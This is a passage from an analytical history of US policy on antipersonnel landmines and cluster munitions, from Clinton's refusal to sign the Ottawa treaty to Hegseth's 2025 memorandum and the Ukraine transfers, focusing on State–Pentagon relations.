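Clinton complained that the treaty treated countries unequally. It allowed antitank mines with anti-handling devices, which go off when somebody tries to move the mine. Some American allies protected their antitank mines this way, while the United States used mixed systems, which protected them with separate antipersonnel mines. His point about the military function was reasonable, but an anti-handling device is part of the antitank mine, whereas the American system scattered additional mines that could kill a person who had never touched one. Exempting them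 would have allowed a type of antipersonnel mine under a treaty meant to abolish them all.

Other governments had several reasons to refuse. They did not want to open loopholes, and Jody Williams, who coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, had urged them in June not to weaken the treaty for any country. Leahy had argued in 1996 that if the United States kept an exception, Russia would want one for Chechnya and India would want one for Kashmir. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that fairness also mattered, because the drafters were reluctant to exempt an expensive mine made mainly by the United States while forbidding poor countries to use the cheap ones they could make themselves. The American proposal also offered the other governments little in return, since they could finish the treaty without the United States.

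The administration did compromise. Clinton thanked the Joint Chiefs, especially their vice chairman, General Joseph Ralston, for changing their position three times during the talks. The administration still did not get the two-thirds majority it needed. On 17 September Clinton said he could not "in good conscience" add America's name to the treaty because he would not risk his soldiers' safety. Eighty-nine countries adopted the treaty in Oslo.

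### Explanations for the refusal

The Chiefs' opposition is the obvious explanation. Time reported that Clinton pressed the Pentagon hard to endorse the treaty but gave in when the Chiefs stayed united against it. "He couldn't take on the Chiefs," a retired four-star general told the magazine. Some State Department and White House officials argued that staying out would do too much human and political damage, whatever the military's concerns, but they could not change the outcome.

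The Chiefs had not been this united in March 1996, when Shalikashvili leaned towards a ban and two of the four services had little use for the mines. The review seems to have settled their differences by narrowing the question to the uses that the Army and the Marines cared about most. An Air Force general could agree that Korea was a special case without his own service losing anything. The campaigners' success may also have brought the Chiefs together, because a treaty in 1997 would have taken away mines they had just said they needed in the 1996 review.

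Chester put more weight on solidarity between the departments, finding no real split between State and Defense in 1995 and 1996. State negotiated for tighter rules without a ban, and never offered more than the Pentagon would accept. This fits the public record up to May 1996, but that record is only what the government showed outsiders. Negotiators who stayed within the Pentagon's limits may have agreed with them or known they could not change them. Albright's private letter, which became public only through a leak, shows that at least one senior diplomat disagreed. By 1997 the press was reporting an open difference between the departments.

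Clinton's poor standing with the military also mattered. He had avoided service in Vietnam and had begun his presidency with a bruising fight over whether gay people could serve in the armed forces. At a White House dinner shortly before the May 1996 announcement, Muller and Jones cornered him for ten minutes. By Muller's account, Clinton said he supported a ban but worried about a rupture with the military. Muller was a disappointed campaigner and so not a neutral source, but his account matches what the *Washington Post* heard about Clinton's advisers, who feared a repeat of the fight over gay service members.

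The 1996 election is a weaker explanation. Clinton was running against Bob Dole, a wounded veteran of the Second World War, and did not want to look careless with soldiers' lives. But Dole had supported restrictions on landmines, and Muller complained that no Republicans were arguing to keep the weapon. The election also cannot explain Clinton's decision in September 1997, because by then he had won his second term and could not run again.

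Sigal's *Negotiating Minefields*, a history based on internal documents and interviews with American officials and campaigners, gives a different account. It describes infighting within the administration and the Pentagon, and two of its chapters are called "Civilian Deference to Service Interests" and "The President Fails to Push the Military". In this account, the Chiefs won partly because the civilians above them let them win. *Time*'s report of heavy presidential pressure seems to contradict this, but Clinton could have pushed the Chiefs for concessions and still let them decide whether the concessions were enough.

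The earlier disputes make Sigal's explanation more convincing. On biological weapons and nuclear tests, the secretary of defense had backed the strictest option. Nobody inside the government did the same for landmines. Connolly might have tried, but he was too junior and had lost his job. The retired officers had the authority, but they did not attend the meetings where officials decided the American position.

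The diplomats' late start also did damage. By sending the question to Geneva in January 1997, Clinton left American negotiators as observers while other countries wrote the treaty. They might have won a longer transition if they had joined in the spring, when the drafters were still changing important provisions. An exemption for mixed systems, or a permanent one for Korea, seems less likely, because the governments writing the treaty had come together to ban mines without exceptions. An earlier start would also not have changed the Chiefs' minds about the mines.

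Another reason for Clinton to hesitate was that the treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, which *Time* thought impossible with the Chiefs against it. A bill by Leahy and the Republican Chuck Hagel to end new American deployments of antipersonnel mines had 57 cosponsors, a majority of the Senate but ten short of two-thirds. The Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999, even though the Chiefs supported it, suggests that this worry was sound. But it does not fully excuse Clinton's refusal to sign, because a president can sign a treaty and observe it while the Senate waits, as Clinton was already doing with the test ban, which he had signed a year earlier.

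### Deadlines and a conditional promise

On the day he refused to sign, Clinton ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives to antipersonnel mines so that the United States could stop using them everywhere except Korea by 2003. Alternatives for Korea were to be ready by 2006. General Jones agreed to advise Clinton and Cohen on the work. Clinton also proposed spending about a quarter more on mine clearance than the $68 million already planned for the following year. Seventeen months earlier, Leahy and the newspapers had rejected a Pentagon offer with an end date of 2010, so the campaign had brought the dates forward by several years.

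In the spring of 1998, Leahy won a further concession, a conditional promise that the United States would join the treaty. His moratorium was due to bar American forces from using antipersonnel mines for a year from February 1999, and the administration wanted Congress to repeal or waive it. *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First* (Leklem, 1998) reported that Leahy agreed to this in return for the promise. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, made the promise in a letter of 15 May 1998. The United States would sign by 2006 if it succeeded in "identifying and fielding suitable alternatives" to its antipersonnel mines and mixed antitank systems (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy*). Clinton confirmed the policy in a classified directive that June.

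The letter went further than the September 1997 speech in two ways. It committed the United States to joining the actual treaty, whereas Clinton had offered only to sign one that met American requirements. It also directed the Pentagon to look for a replacement for the mixed systems, which American negotiators had tried to exempt in Oslo. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Humanitarian Demining*, the search was to cover substitutes for the antipersonnel mines in those systems, as well as other technologies or tactics that would let the military do without the systems.

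Leahy was delighted. He said the United States would now undoubtedly sign, and the only question was whether it would do so before 2006. He had traded a one-year moratorium on use, which was already law, for a conditional promise to sign, because he thought a commitment to the treaty mattered more.

The trade was risky because the Pentagon ran the search for alternatives, and its judgement would carry the most weight in deciding whether they were suitable. If it found none, the United States could stay outside the treaty without breaking the promise. Under the test ban safeguards, the tests had already stopped when the military got its laboratories and experiments. With landmines, the military could keep its weapons until the alternatives arrived, so it had less reason to hurry. Analysts had told the Los Angeles Times in September 1997 that the search did not look promising, and Leahy was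 soon reported to be planning an amendment to get the search more money.

The administration moved much faster on the mines it had already agreed to give up, which did not include the stocks it kept for Korea and for training. The Army destroyed the last 80 of them at a depot in Indiana on 30 June 1998, 18 months ahead of schedule, according to USINFO's *Deborah G. Rosenblum Says U.S. 18 Months Ahead of Schedule* (1998). The State Department's *Anti-Personnel Landmines (APL)* (1999) put the total destroyed by the following February at 3.3 million.

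The Conference on Disarmament was still no closer to a ban. Three days before the ceremony in Indiana, Clinton and the Chinese government had issued a *Joint Statement on Anti-Personnel Landmines* (The American Presidency Project, 1998), in which they agreed to work toward starting landmine talks at the Conference. By then more than 120 countries had signed the Ottawa treaty. The United States had promised to join them by 2006, but keeping that promise depended on whoever was president as the date approached, and George W. Bush dropped it in 2004.

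## American landmine policy since 2001

On his last full day in office in January 2001, Clinton urged George W. Bush to "take the steps necessary" for the United States to join the Ottawa treaty eventually. He also left Bush an awkward decision about replacements for the mines. The Pentagon's search for them had cost about $150 million and produced two candidates, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Urges Bush to Sign Ottawa Convention*. The Pentagon admitted that one, an artillery munition, would not "technically comply" with the treaty. The treaty allowed the other, a mine that a soldier set off by remote control, but the military could modify it to explode when somebody came near.

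Neither Bush nor any later president joined the treaty. Presidents have instead limited the mines on their own authority, and their successors have repeatedly changed the rules. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, counted seven American landmine policies between 1996 and 2024. An eighth followed in December 2025.

### Bush's rule on persistent mines

American officials call mines without a self-destruct mechanism "persistent". In February 2004 the Bush administration announced that it would use persistent antipersonnel mines only in Korea's demilitarised zone, and would stop using them altogether after 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022). American forces could keep using self-destructing mines anywhere, indefinitely.

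Bush's policy placed few new limits on the military. Clinton had already restricted persistent mines to Korea and training in 1996, so Bush's main addition was a deadline for ending their use in Korea. Bush also dropped the promise to sign the mine ban treaty by 2006, which let the military keep the self-destructing mines that the Joint Chiefs had fought for in 1997. The policy therefore suited the Pentagon, but that does not show that the State Department opposed it. The Congressional Research Service attributes the decision to the administration as a whole, and it is unclear what either department argued beforehand.

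### Obama's five-year review

President Barack Obama's administration announced a new review in November 2009. In March 2010, campaigners visited dozens of American embassies to ask the United States to join the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Common Dreams' *Time for United States to Join the Mine Ban Treaty* (2010). The administration announced the review's first results on 27 June 2014, the last day of a treaty conference in Mozambique. The United States would stop producing and acquiring antipersonnel mines, even to replace those that expired. Just Security adds that the Defense Department was to study alternatives and the effect of giving up the mines completely.

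The limit on use came that September. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* lists the terms: American forces would not use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, would not help anyone outside the peninsula do what the treaty prohibits, and would destroy any stocks not needed to defend South Korea. Obama put the rules into Presidential Policy Directive 37 (PPD-37) in January 2016.

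The production ban had little immediate effect because the newest American mines dated from 1997. The September rule was a real concession, since it took self-destructing mines away from commanders everywhere except Korea. In December 2014 the State Department said the administration was looking for solutions that would "ultimately allow us to accede to the convention" and still let the United States defend South Korea. But the Pentagon had the job of studying the alternatives, as it had after 1998. The review's length suggests a hard argument inside the government, but it doesn't show who took which side.

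### The Pentagon writes its own policy

On 31 January 2020 Mark Esper, President Trump's secretary of defense, replaced Obama's landmine policy, PPD-37, with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). Esper wrote that Trump had decided to cancel PPD-37 and had directed the department to develop a new policy. He cited an internal study completed in 2018. According to MilitarySpot, a Pentagon official told reporters that the study took about a year and covered diplomatic and political questions as well as military ones. So Pentagon staff had weighed the diplomatic costs themselves, whether or not they asked the State Department.

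The new policy kept the ban on persistent mines. Every other mine had to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup deactivation feature. Esper removed the geographic limits and let combatant commanders, the four-star officers in charge of American forces in each region, authorise the mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". A Defense Department official replied that "war is exceptional" when a reporter asked what counted as exceptional.

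According to MilitarySpot's account of the briefing, officials told reporters that the secretary of defense would have to approve any plan to use mines outside Korea. Under the memorandum, however, the commander approved their use and then notified the secretary as soon as practicable.

Pentagon officials put the chance that one of the mines would stay active past its set time at six in a million (The Washington Times, 2020). The Stimson Center later replied that the mines were nearly 30 years old and that nobody could predict how often they would fail. It added that even a mine that works perfectly can kill a child before its timer runs out.

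The transfer of the policy from the president to the secretary of defense may matter more than any of these rules. The secretary of state can object to a presidential directive in the White House committees, but a secretary of defense does not need another department's agreement to write to his own subordinates. Esper addressed his memorandum to the service secretaries, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the combatant commanders and other Pentagon officials. Once the Pentagon controlled the policy, a later secretary could loosen it in the same way, and diplomats who disagreed would have had to persuade the president to take back the decision.

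### Biden's restoration and the mines for Ukraine

President Joe Biden reversed Trump's policy, which he had called "reckless". His administration announced a review in April 2021. On 21 June 2022 the White House restored the bans on production and on use outside Korea, and prohibited exports except for work such as mine clearance. The policy became National Security Memorandum 17 (NSM-17). In March 2023 the Pentagon issued its own rules for carrying it out.

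A State Department official, Stanley Brown, explained the policy to the press. He said South Korea owned the minefields in the demilitarised zone, but the United States still could not join the Ottawa treaty because members may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. Joining would therefore prevent American forces from meeting their obligations to South Korea, which relied on mines. The Stimson Center argues that South Korea's control of the mines removes this obstacle. Brown referred a question about progress on alternatives to the Pentagon. His briefing does not reveal what State had argued in private.

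Congress was also a possible source of opposition. In September 2022 the senior Republicans on the four armed services and foreign relations committees wrote to both departments and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to raise concerns about the review. They asked how commanders could seek waivers to use mines outside Korea, and whether the new policy would give Russia, China or North Korea any reason to join the treaty.

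In November 2024, before the policy was repealed, Biden himself departed from it by approving a shipment of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Lloyd Austin, his secretary of defense, said the Ukrainians needed something to slow the Russians down, and White House officials said Russia was relying more on infantry to attack Ukrainian positions, according to *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024). Austin stressed that the mines would self-destruct. Twelve days later the administration agreed to send a second batch.

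The transfer contradicted NSM-17, which prohibited both exports of this kind and helping a country outside Korea to break the treaty's rules. Ukraine had ratified the treaty in 2005 and could not withdraw during a war. The transfer also conflicted with the export moratorium that Clinton had made permanent in 1997. Mine survivors protested at a treaty conference in Cambodia that month, as Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) recorded.

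Austin publicly made the military case for the shipment, but it is not known whether the State Department supported or resisted it. Biden did not need a vote in Congress or a formal withdrawal to set his own rule aside, which shows how little a directive binds the president who issued it.

### Hegseth's memorandum

On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of war, returned landmine policy to the Pentagon in a memorandum (Department of War, 2025). In it he rescinded the Pentagon's 2023 rules and wrote that Trump had rescinded NSM-17. He gave his under secretary for policy 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to recommend a replacement. He gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs 45 days to identify gaps in American forces' ability to keep an enemy out of an area.

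Hegseth left the reviewers little to decide. He wrote that he expected the new policy to set no geographic limits on planning for or using mines, give combatant commanders the authority to use them, and stop the destruction of working mines. An attached interim policy put all three into effect immediately and will apply until Hegseth signs a permanent one.

Much of the text repeats Esper's memorandum word for word, including the case for mines as a "force multiplier" that lets a smaller force hold off a larger one. The ban on persistent mines and the 30-day limit also remain, and commanders again notify the secretary after authorising use. The main difference is that Hegseth's rules allow the services to destroy only mines that are unsafe or do not work, whereas Esper had continued to destroy the persistent mines left in inactive stockpiles.

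Hegseth named the State Department in one sentence, which told the under secretary to consult it and other agencies on clearing unexploded weapons, destroying conventional weapons and the government's humanitarian mine action programme. State runs or funds work in these areas. Hegseth did not ask for its views on where American forces might lay mines or who could approve their use, and he assigned the rest of the review to Pentagon offices and military commands. State could still have objected through the White House, but nothing public shows that it did.

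The Washington Post revealed the memorandum in a report that the Daily Herald carried as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The report said that Trump had also rescinded the mine action programme, but that seems to be a misreading. The rescinded directive has the programme's name in its title, but Hegseth told his staff to consult State about how to meet Trump's intentions for the programme.

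In the same report, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association disputed the military argument, saying the United States faced no threat that made mines useful on balance. Wider pressure on governments to give up mines had also weakened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

No permanent policy appears to have come out by late November 2026, almost nine months after the deadline. Hegseth had little reason to hurry, because the interim policy already gave commanders the freedom he wanted. Human Rights Watch had asked him in April what the current rules were and whether they had changed, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026).

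### How long the limits lasted

| Date | Issued by | Antipersonnel mines outside Korea |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Bush administration | Self-destructing mines allowed |
| September 2014 | Obama administration; presidential directive from 2016 | No use |
| January 2020 | Secretary of defense, after Trump cancelled the directive | Self-destructing mines allowed; combatant commanders approve |
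| June 2022 | White House; presidential memorandum | No use |
| December 2025 | Secretary of war, after Trump rescinded the memorandum | Self-destructing mines allowed; combatant commanders approve |

The two bans on landmine use outside Korea lasted less than nine years in total. Obama's officials took almost five years to produce the first, and Biden's took 14 months to restore it. Both times, the next president ended the ban simply by deciding to.

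Destroying the mines would have been harder to undo than banning their use. Obama promised in 2014 to destroy those not needed to defend South Korea, and Biden repeated the promise in 2022. Brown estimated that year that the United States still had three million antipersonnel mines, but he did not say how many were needed for South Korea, so it is impossible to tell how many the promise covered. Still, a large stockpile had survived the first ban, so a president who wanted to lift the second did not have to build a new stockpile.

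### Why American forces hardly used the mines

The United States last used antipersonnel mines in large numbers in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. The Stimson Center records only one use since then, of a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. Policy restrictions do not explain this low use well. Before September 2014 no president had stopped American forces from using self-destructing mines, yet they used almost none in the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. They were free to use them again from January 2020 to June 2022 and are not known to have done so.

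The wars probably explain more. Mines are most useful against a large force advancing across open ground, but American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq mostly fought insurgents and needed to move freely. Some officers also doubted the weapon's value. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group, cites General Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, and a 2002 report by Congress's auditors, which found that some commanders in the Gulf War had been reluctant to lay mines that could slow or kill their own troops.

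Policy could still have had an indirect effect. Many American allies belonged to the Ottawa treaty and could not help to lay mines, and an officer who planned to use them would have expected questions from allies and Congress. This effect is hard to measure. The bans were tested most when a commander wanted to use mines, which may have happened rarely.

The United States may have used antivehicle mines in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Images from the southern suburbs of Shiraz appeared to show American BLU-91/B antivehicle mines, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. Three weapons experts identified the mines for Bellingcat, an open-source research group. The mines come from Gator, an air-dropped system, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have it. Iranian state television said the devices had killed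 several people. CBS could not verify the images, and the American command for the region declined to comment.

That November, the *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reported only that American forces "may have used antivehicle mines" from Gator in or near populated areas, as quoted by Common Dreams (2026). It listed the United States only as "possibly" a recent user of mines. Human Rights Watch, which contributed to the report, left the United States off its own list of countries that had used antipersonnel mines.

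The Ottawa treaty does not prohibit antivehicle mines, and neither did NSM-17, but Gator is designed to scatter antipersonnel mines with them. If American aircraft dropped the standard mixture near Shiraz, they used a weapon that Biden's policy had prohibited there and that a combatant commander could now approve. That would be the best evidence so far that the ban had constrained anyone. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth whether the drops had included antipersonnel mines, and the published images are inconclusive.

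## The cluster munitions convention and the State Department's defence of the Pentagon's position

Ten years after the Ottawa talks, governments frustrated with negotiations in Geneva again wrote their own treaty, this time to ban cluster munitions. The State Department publicly defended the weapon and lobbied allies to protect the American military's freedom to use it. Almost no evidence has become public that anyone in the department objected in 2007 or 2008. The first reported disagreement with the Pentagon came in 2023, over shipping cluster munitions to Ukraine.

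### Submunitions and duds

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Military officials value it against targets that are moving or spread out. In *Cluster Munitions Talks Gain Steam*, Pomper reports their argument that one pilot can hit a column of tanks that would otherwise take many dangerous flights. In 2004 the Pentagon told Congress that it had about 5.5 million of these weapons, containing some 728 million submunitions, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, a country profile by the campaign for a ban.

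The wide spread endangers civilians nearby during an attack. Some submunitions also fail to explode, and these duds can kill whoever disturbs them years later. The share that fails is called the dud rate.

Suppose an artillery unit fires 100 American M864 shells at one target. Each shell holds 72 submunitions, so the unit scatters 7,200.

| Dud rate | Origin of the figure | Duds left by 100 shells |
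|---|---|---|
| 1% | The Pentagon's 2008 standard | 72 |
| 2.35% | The maximum the Pentagon claimed, from its own tests, for shells it sent to Ukraine | 169 |
| 6% to 14% | Historical data on the same submunitions | 432 to 1,008 |

Cluster submunitions tend to fail more often in combat than in tests, because battlefields have soft soil and thick vegetation, and stockpiled weapons have old fuses. The maker of Israel's M85 submunition advertised a hazardous dud rate below 0.1%. Researchers who examined M85 strikes in Lebanon found that about 10% had failed, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026).

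The Pentagon had also made an exception to its own rules. In 2001 William Cohen, then secretary of defense, ordered that submunitions produced from the 2005 fiscal year onward must work at least 99% of the time. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the treaty published by the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that when a new rocket missed that target, the Pentagon granted it a waiver allowing a dud rate of 4% at some ranges. A volley of 12 of these rockets, with 404 submunitions in each, could leave more than 190 duds and still comply with the waiver.

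### The Oslo talks

In the summer of 2006 Israel fired as many as four million submunitions into Lebanon, and UN officials estimated that up to a million did not explode. That November the members of the CCW again failed to agree on negotiations, so Norway started its own. In February 2007, 46 countries met in Oslo and promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008.

The United States stayed away. That same month, State Department spokesman Sean McCormack told reporters that cluster munitions had "a place and a use" in arsenals if the technology and rules of engagement were right (JURIST, *US rejects international call to ban cluster munitions*, 2007).

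American delegates had opposed even discussing new rules on cluster munitions in Geneva until June 2007, when Ronald Bettauer of the State Department announced that the United States would negotiate limits there, though not a ban. The Washington Times (2007) reported that he attributed the change to an internal review, prompted partly by other countries' concerns. Borrie writes that it looked to some observers like a tactic to stop governments from defecting to the Oslo talks. The timing fits that suspicion, since the United States had refused for years and changed its position four months after the first Oslo meeting.

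State's officials also played down the harm. Richard Kidd, who ran the department's Office of Weapons Removal and Abatement, told the CCW that the danger to civilians was "episodic, manageable within current response mechanisms". In February 2008 his bureau claimed in a fact sheet that early estimates of the damage in Afghanistan, Bosnia and Iraq had been "grossly off the mark", though it did not dispute the UN's assessment of Lebanon.

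Kidd's office paid for clearing mines and duds around the world, and American diplomats regularly cited that spending when they argued against a ban. The office belonged to the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, the part of State that works most closely with the Pentagon. With ACDA gone, no separate agency was left to argue for the treaty.

### Article 21

American diplomats did not attend the Oslo talks, but they raised concerns in the capitals of the governments taking part, mainly about joint operations. The draft treaty forbade members to assist anyone with cluster munitions, so an ally that signed might break it just by joining an operation in which American forces used them. In late 2007 American embassies circulated a paper in some NATO countries warning that the ban on assistance would disrupt shared planning, training, logistics and combat. *Proposed Treaty Threatens Operations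 with NATO Allies* (Noel, 2008) reports that Joseph Benkert, a senior Pentagon official, made the same case to online journalists in February 2008.

Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan took up the complaint. Norway, a NATO member, disagreed. Its lawyers pointed out that coalition partners often have different treaty obligations and still fight together.

The lobbying largely succeeded. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 countries adopted in Dublin on 30 May 2008, bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of nearly all cluster munitions. But Article 21 lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use them.

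The State Department then tried to get the broadest possible reading of that article. WikiLeaks later published 428 American cables about cluster munitions, written between 2003 and 2010. On 1 December 2008, two days before the signing ceremony, the department sent embassies its *Demarche to NATO and Coalition Partners on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). The department understood Article 21 to bar members' personnel only from using the weapons or directly requesting their use. It told embassies to ask governments to consult Washington before doing anything that might harm military cooperation. It particularly feared that a narrow reading would stop American forces from storing cluster munitions in allied countries or moving them through those countries.

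Afghanistan was the most awkward case. In February 2008 President Hamid Karzai and his foreign minister assured the American ambassador that they would not sign the convention, but on 3 December Karzai overruled the minister at the last moment and signed. On 29 December the US State Department sent its embassy the *Demarche to Afghanistan On Cluster Munitions* (2008), which told diplomats to approach the foreign and defence ministries quietly. They were to argue that Article 21 allowed American forces to store, transport and use cluster munitions in Afghanistan even though the country had signed.

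If the Afghans asked, the embassy could admit to a "very small stockpile" of cluster munitions in the country. State also told it to warn that without them American forces would need more large single warheads, which would raise the risk to civilians. State had adopted this argument in full from the military.

Some allies did not agree to keep the weapons. The United States removed its stocks from Norway in 2010, and Britain announced the same year that no foreign stocks remained on its territory.

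### Looking for dissent

The December 2008 cables came after the government had settled its policy, so they cannot show what diplomats had argued beforehand. Nothing like Albright's letter on landmines has surfaced for 2007 and 2008.

The press report of the 2007 review mentioned no split between the departments. Borrie interviewed more than 90 people for his history, and his account of American policy describes pressure on allies but no dispute in Washington. In April 2008 officials from both departments told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that ratifying the remaining CCW measures would help the United States negotiate on cluster munitions.

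The change of president made little difference. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, said in 2009 that American security interests "cannot be fully ensured consistent with the terms" of the convention. *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Groves and Bromund, 2011), a Heritage Foundation report, cited him in support. In November 2011 Koh briefed reporters jointly with a Pentagon official, William Lietzau.

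On the present evidence, State and the Pentagon agreed about the ban, so it makes little sense to count the American refusal to join the treaty as a defeat for State. Some diplomats may well have favoured the treaty, and unpublished papers could show that they did.

### Gates's policy and the weaker protocol

On 19 June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates signed a new Pentagon policy on cluster munitions. After 2018, American forces would use only those that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, a limit Gates said "will not be waived". Until then, a combatant commander had to approve any use of cluster munitions that did not meet the standard, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Cluster Use Alleged; U.S. Clarifies Policy*.

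This was a large concession, because only one American weapon, the CBU-105 bomb, met the standard. The Pentagon would have had to give up more than 99.9% of its stocks, according to an estimate in an earlier edition of Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

When Britain and Australia asked about the ten-year wait, the US State Department answered in its *Q&A On New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008) that the military needed the time to develop and buy replacements. Each service would check its own weapons' dud rates, including after use in combat.

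In Geneva the United States proposed a similar bargain for all countries, a binding CCW protocol that would phase in technical improvements. Russia, China and other large producers were never going to sign the Oslo treaty, and American diplomats argued that a weaker rule covering those countries' stocks would protect more people. This is a serious argument, and Robert Bell had made much the same one about landmines. But it depended on Russia and China accepting a meaningful rule, and both had resisted the 1% standard as too expensive and technically demanding. State acknowledged in its December cable that the big producers still had problems with the draft.

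The talks failed in November 2008 because, by State's account, 25 of the ban's strongest supporters demanded wording almost identical to the Oslo treaty's. This time the consensus rule let the ban's supporters block a text they thought too weak. Negotiations continued for three more years. Koh and Lietzau made a last public appeal in the US State Department's *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011), but the members did not adopt the protocol that month. The United States has not proposed further CCW talks on the weapon.

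### What moved the Pentagon

Gates gave up more than the State Department is known to have asked for. His policy came out of a year-long review that must have begun around the time the United States agreed to negotiate in Geneva, a few months after the first Oslo meeting. News reports at the time, such as Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure*, attributed the change to growing international pressure. Close allies were about to outlaw a weapon that American forces might use beside them, and the Pentagon needed a concession to offer.

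In September 2006 Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy lost a vote to block exports of cluster munitions to countries that would not promise to keep them out of populated areas. In December 2007 Congress prohibited, for one year, the export of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1%, and it has kept renewing that limit. Buyers also had to agree to use the weapons only against clearly defined military targets and away from civilians. So when Gates chose 1% for American forces, the figure was already the legal standard for foreign customers and Cohen's standard for new production.

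The export limit hurt the manufacturers. The Pentagon's sales agency decided in 2011 that only the CBU-105 qualified for export. Saudi Arabia bought some, and in May 2016 the Obama administration suspended cluster munition transfers to the kingdom after reports of their use in civilian areas of Yemen. That August, Textron, the last American producer, announced that it would stop making the bomb. It cited falling orders and a political environment that made sales approvals hard to get. State licenses arms exports, so it may have helped hold up the approvals, but Textron did not say who was responsible.

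The treaty's effect on American use is harder to judge. The United States has used cluster munitions only once since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in a strike in Yemen in December 2009. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) argues that the country has benefited from the stigma the treaty attached to the weapon. But as with landmines, American forces were mostly fighting insurgents, who rarely offer the massed targets the weapon was designed for.

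### The end of the deadline

On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before Gates's deadline, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. The new policy let the military keep its existing cluster munitions until it had enough better ones, and set no deadline for replacing them. Commanders could still approve their use. The Congressional Research Service concluded that this had "essentially reversed the 2008 policy", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* reported. Gates had ruled out waivers, but Shanahan did not need one because he could withdraw the memorandum. There is no public record of what State thought.

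Shanahan did keep some limits on new purchases. A new weapon had to leave no more than 1% of its submunitions unexploded, have certain electronic fuses and self-destruct features, or fall outside the convention's ban. The third test used the definition in a treaty the Pentagon had rejected.

### Ukraine and a reported disagreement

Ukraine began asking for American cluster munitions in 2022. President Biden was reluctant at first because so many countries had banned them, officials told CNN, whose report KSL NewsRadio ran as *US to send cluster munitions banned by over 100 nations to Ukraine*. By the summer of 2023, Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells during its counteroffensive, and the Pentagon recommended sending cluster shells until production caught up.

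The State Department held out longer. Four sources told Foreign Policy's newsletter *Situation Report* (2023) that it was one of the last agencies to resist before it "relented" and recommended the transfer. In *Tortured path to US decision to send Ukraine cluster munitions*, a senior State official similarly said that the coming shortage of shells and Ukraine's assurances helped Secretary of State Antony Blinken overcome his humanitarian concerns. Blinken then spoke in favour of the transfer at a meeting of top national security officials, according to a New York Times report relayed in 23ABC's *Biden administration expected to approve cluster munitions for Ukraine*.

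All of this comes from unnamed officials, some of whom had an interest in showing that their department had agonised over the decision. Still, their accounts agree that the departments differed and that State eventually accepted the Pentagon's recommendation. State's reluctance may have delayed the shipments, although Biden's doubts could explain the delay just as well.

Ukraine's defence minister publicly promised that his forces would not fire cluster munitions in cities or into Russia and would record where they used them, and American diplomats pointed to these promises, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances* describes. It is unclear whether the State Department had insisted on them.

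Biden announced the transfer on 7 July. The shells' dud rate exceeded Congress's 1% limit, so he relied on a law that lets a president provide aid despite export restrictions if he judges it vital to American security. The Pentagon said that five tests between 1998 and 2020 supported its figure of 2.35%, but it kept the test data classified. On 13 July the House of Representatives rejected a ban on such transfers to Ukraine by 276 votes to 147, and more shipments followed.

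### The Israeli shell

In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million no-bid contract to buy new cluster shells from Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The Intercept revealed the deal in February 2026. *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Cluster Munitions Purchase* (Jacobs and Houlahan, 2026), which three other House members also signed, gives the contract's ceiling as $829.1 million. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Army has since sought bids to make at least 30,000 of the shells a year in the United States.

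The shell, called the XM1208, scatters nine bomblets, each meant to explode in the air and throw out 1,200 pieces of tungsten. Its designers aimed for a dud rate below 1%. At 1%, 100 shells would leave nine duds, while 100 of the older M864 shells would leave 72 because each carries more bomblets. If the new bomblets failed as often as the M85 did in Lebanon, 100 XM1208 shells would leave about 90 duds. No field data are public. The Army says the shell meets the Pentagon's policy, and it might have met Gates's standard too.

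The treaty's stigma influenced the shell's private manufacturer but did not stop Israel or the US Army from pursuing the weapon. Another Israeli state company, IMI Systems, developed the original version. Elbit, a private firm, bought IMI in 2018 and cancelled the shell after a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the convention. Israel then set up Tomer, which had no such investors to satisfy, and the US Army adopted the design.

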